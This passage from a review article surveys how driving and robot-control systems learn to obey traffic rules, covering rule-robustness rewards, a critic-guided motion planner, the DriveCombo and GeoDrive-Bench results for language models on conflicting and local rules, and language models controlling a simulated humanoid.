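It's also unclear what these percentages are shares of. The 5.9% for following distance doesn't match the 10% implied by the earlier score, so they may be shares of all test scenes. In that case, 6.1% could be most of the scenes where someone was waiting to cross. If they are shares of the scenes where the rule applied, the model learned to give way 94% of the time with no give-way rule in its reward. That is possible, because the RL stage also made the model much better at copying, cutting its average throttle error from 47% to 19%. Training with the copying penalty alone would have separated the effect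 of copying from that of the rule rewards.

### A critic for German motorway rules

Following distance calls for a learner that looks further ahead. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, built one for German motorway rules without any language model. Their reward is the robustness of each rule, a number that says how far the car is from breaking it, or how badly it is breaking it. In a simplified version for following distance,

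$$\rho=d-d_{\text{safe}}$$

where $d$ is the gap to the car ahead and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the gap the rule requires. If the rule requires 50 metres, a gap of 60 gives +10, a gap of 40 gives −10 and a gap of 20 gives −30. Opening the gap from 20 metres to 21 therefore improves the reward, although the car is still breaking the rule. A check that returns only +1 or −1 would register no change.

Methods such as PPO train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the return. Huang and colleagues keep the critic but replace the actor with a conventional motion planner. The planner generates possible paths for the car and compares them using the critic's output. Because the critic predicts future reward, it can penalize a path that is legal for the next few seconds but leads to a violation later. The planner's choices are also easier to inspect than a network's.

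The system covers three rules, which the researchers ranked by importance. It did worst on the rule about passing traffic to the left (German law generally forbids overtaking on the right). The published results are training curves and heatmaps of the critic's predictions, with no count of violations. They are reasonable evidence that a critic can learn to predict violations, but they don't establish how often the car obeyed the rules.

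Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff, in *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, also used German motorway data and no language model. They encoded traffic rules as constraints on the learner instead of adding them to the reward, and report effective learning. So neither the rule nor the controller has to involve a language model if an engineer can write the rule down and a program can check it. Dagda and colleagues' system also uses checks written by people.

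### Rules that apply together

A model that has to work out the law for itself needs to know the rules and how they combine. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, wrote about 70,000 multiple-choice questions to test this, based on traffic rules from the United States, China, the UK, Japan and Australia. Each question has four options and comes with four images from a simulated scene. The prompt names the country. There are five levels:

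- **Level 1:** one rule.
- **Level 2:** two compatible rules about fixed things, such as signs and speed limits.
- **Level 3:** two compatible rules about other road users.
- **Level 4:** one rule of each kind.
- **Level 5:** two rules that conflict, for instance a minimum speed of 110 km/h on an expressway and a maximum of 30 km/h in poor visibility.

At level 5, a priority order determines the right answer. Pedestrian safety comes first, then making way for emergency vehicles, then obeying officers directing traffic, then obeying lights, signs and road markings, and finally a few lesser considerations.

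Ma and colleagues tested six proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and eight open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.5V families. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 86.9 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 44.0 |
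| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 43.1 |
| GLM-4.5V | 80.4 | 78.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.5 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 55.4 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 90.3 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 78.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52.5 | 49.2 | 45.7 | 41.9 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned | 85.6 | 80.5 | 75.2 | 72.3 | 50.1 |

Guessing would give 25%, so Llama 3.2 showed no useful ability to tell which rule takes priority. Thirty human drivers got more than 98% right on a sample of 100 questions per level. The models did even worse with more rules, and GPT-5 pro's accuracy fell to 34.8% when five rules conflicted.

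Poor eyesight explains little of this. When a written description replaced the images, GPT-5 pro's score at level 5 rose only to 47.4%.

A small fine-tuned model beat every large untuned one at all five levels. The tuned models also had instructions to reason step by step and access to the traffic codes. With those two aids but no fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 40.9% at level 5, so fine-tuning itself added about 19 points there.

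Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, with instructions to place each scene on the borderline of a rule and to avoid making the safest option always the correct one. In one worked example in those instructions, an ambulance approaches from behind and "maintain the current speed" is wrongly marked as correct, which contradicts the example's own explanation that the car should pull over. Three models then had to approve each question, and people checked a sample of 5%. The human scores suggest that the answers are mostly sound. However, the priority order cites only Chinese law, so a locally correct answer to a question about another country could be marked wrong.

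All fourteen models are also from 2025, and today's leading models may well do better. A model that can answer a question may still not act on the answer when it drives.

Conflicts between rules would also be a problem for Dagda and colleagues' reward, which adds the rule scores with equal weight. An action that gives way to a pedestrian but breaks the distance rule gets the same rule score as one that obeys the distance rule but doesn't give way. To reflect the priority order in DriveCombo, the reward would have to weight the rules differently or rank them strictly.

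Ignorance of local rules is easier to fix. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested open VLMs on driving scenes from six countries without telling them which country each scene came from. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 58.8% of questions correctly, and 77.7% when the prompt included the relevant rule. On questions about what a Japanese scene showed, the rule raised its accuracy from 15.6% to 94.5%. The models could often see Japan's triangular stop sign but didn't know that it meant stop. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason first, without giving it the rule, lowered its overall accuracy to 50.5%.

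When the team also gave models the wrong rule, accuracy dropped noticeably because the models could not tell that the rule didn't fit the scene. An engineer who puts local traffic law in a prompt therefore has to be sure it applies where the car is.

### Whether a separate controller is still needed

The usual reasons for pairing a language model with a trained controller are that language models are slow and can't make fine movements. The second reason has weakened quickly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, could keep only the notes and code it had written, and then made ten scored attempts in new rooms.

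OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model ever got all the laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

The test mostly measures whether the robot finished its task, but the navigation task included something close to a rule, because the robot had to reach its goal without moving a package. Every model managed this in every episode, which is encouraging for a simple, explicit prohibition but doesn't show how the models would handle rules that conflict.

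Language models also hold the top two places in a wider index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system whose architecture was designed for robot control, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. It concluded that the leading models of the time could not control a humanoid without such a controller. The November results suggest that this is changing, although models that write and reuse code are in a sense building their own controllers.

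Speed is a more serious objection, because a moving car can't wait for a model to respond the way a traffic signal or a robot holding a dish usually can. *Robot-Use Agents* lists two current limitations: delays between commands, caused by slow reasoning and internet connections, and lower reliability than established robotic systems, which matters most where safety is at stake. Its author expects both to be overcome.

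A VLA model like Dagda and colleagues' avoids much of that delay because it is small and produces its controls without first writing out its reasoning. A car driven by such a model may no longer need a separate learned controller, but it may still need a separate check on the rules. The logic program that scored the actions in training doesn't run while the model drives, so nothing would block the roughly one in ten actions that broke the following-distance rule. The same program could run in the car as a shield if it had reliable information about what was on the road.
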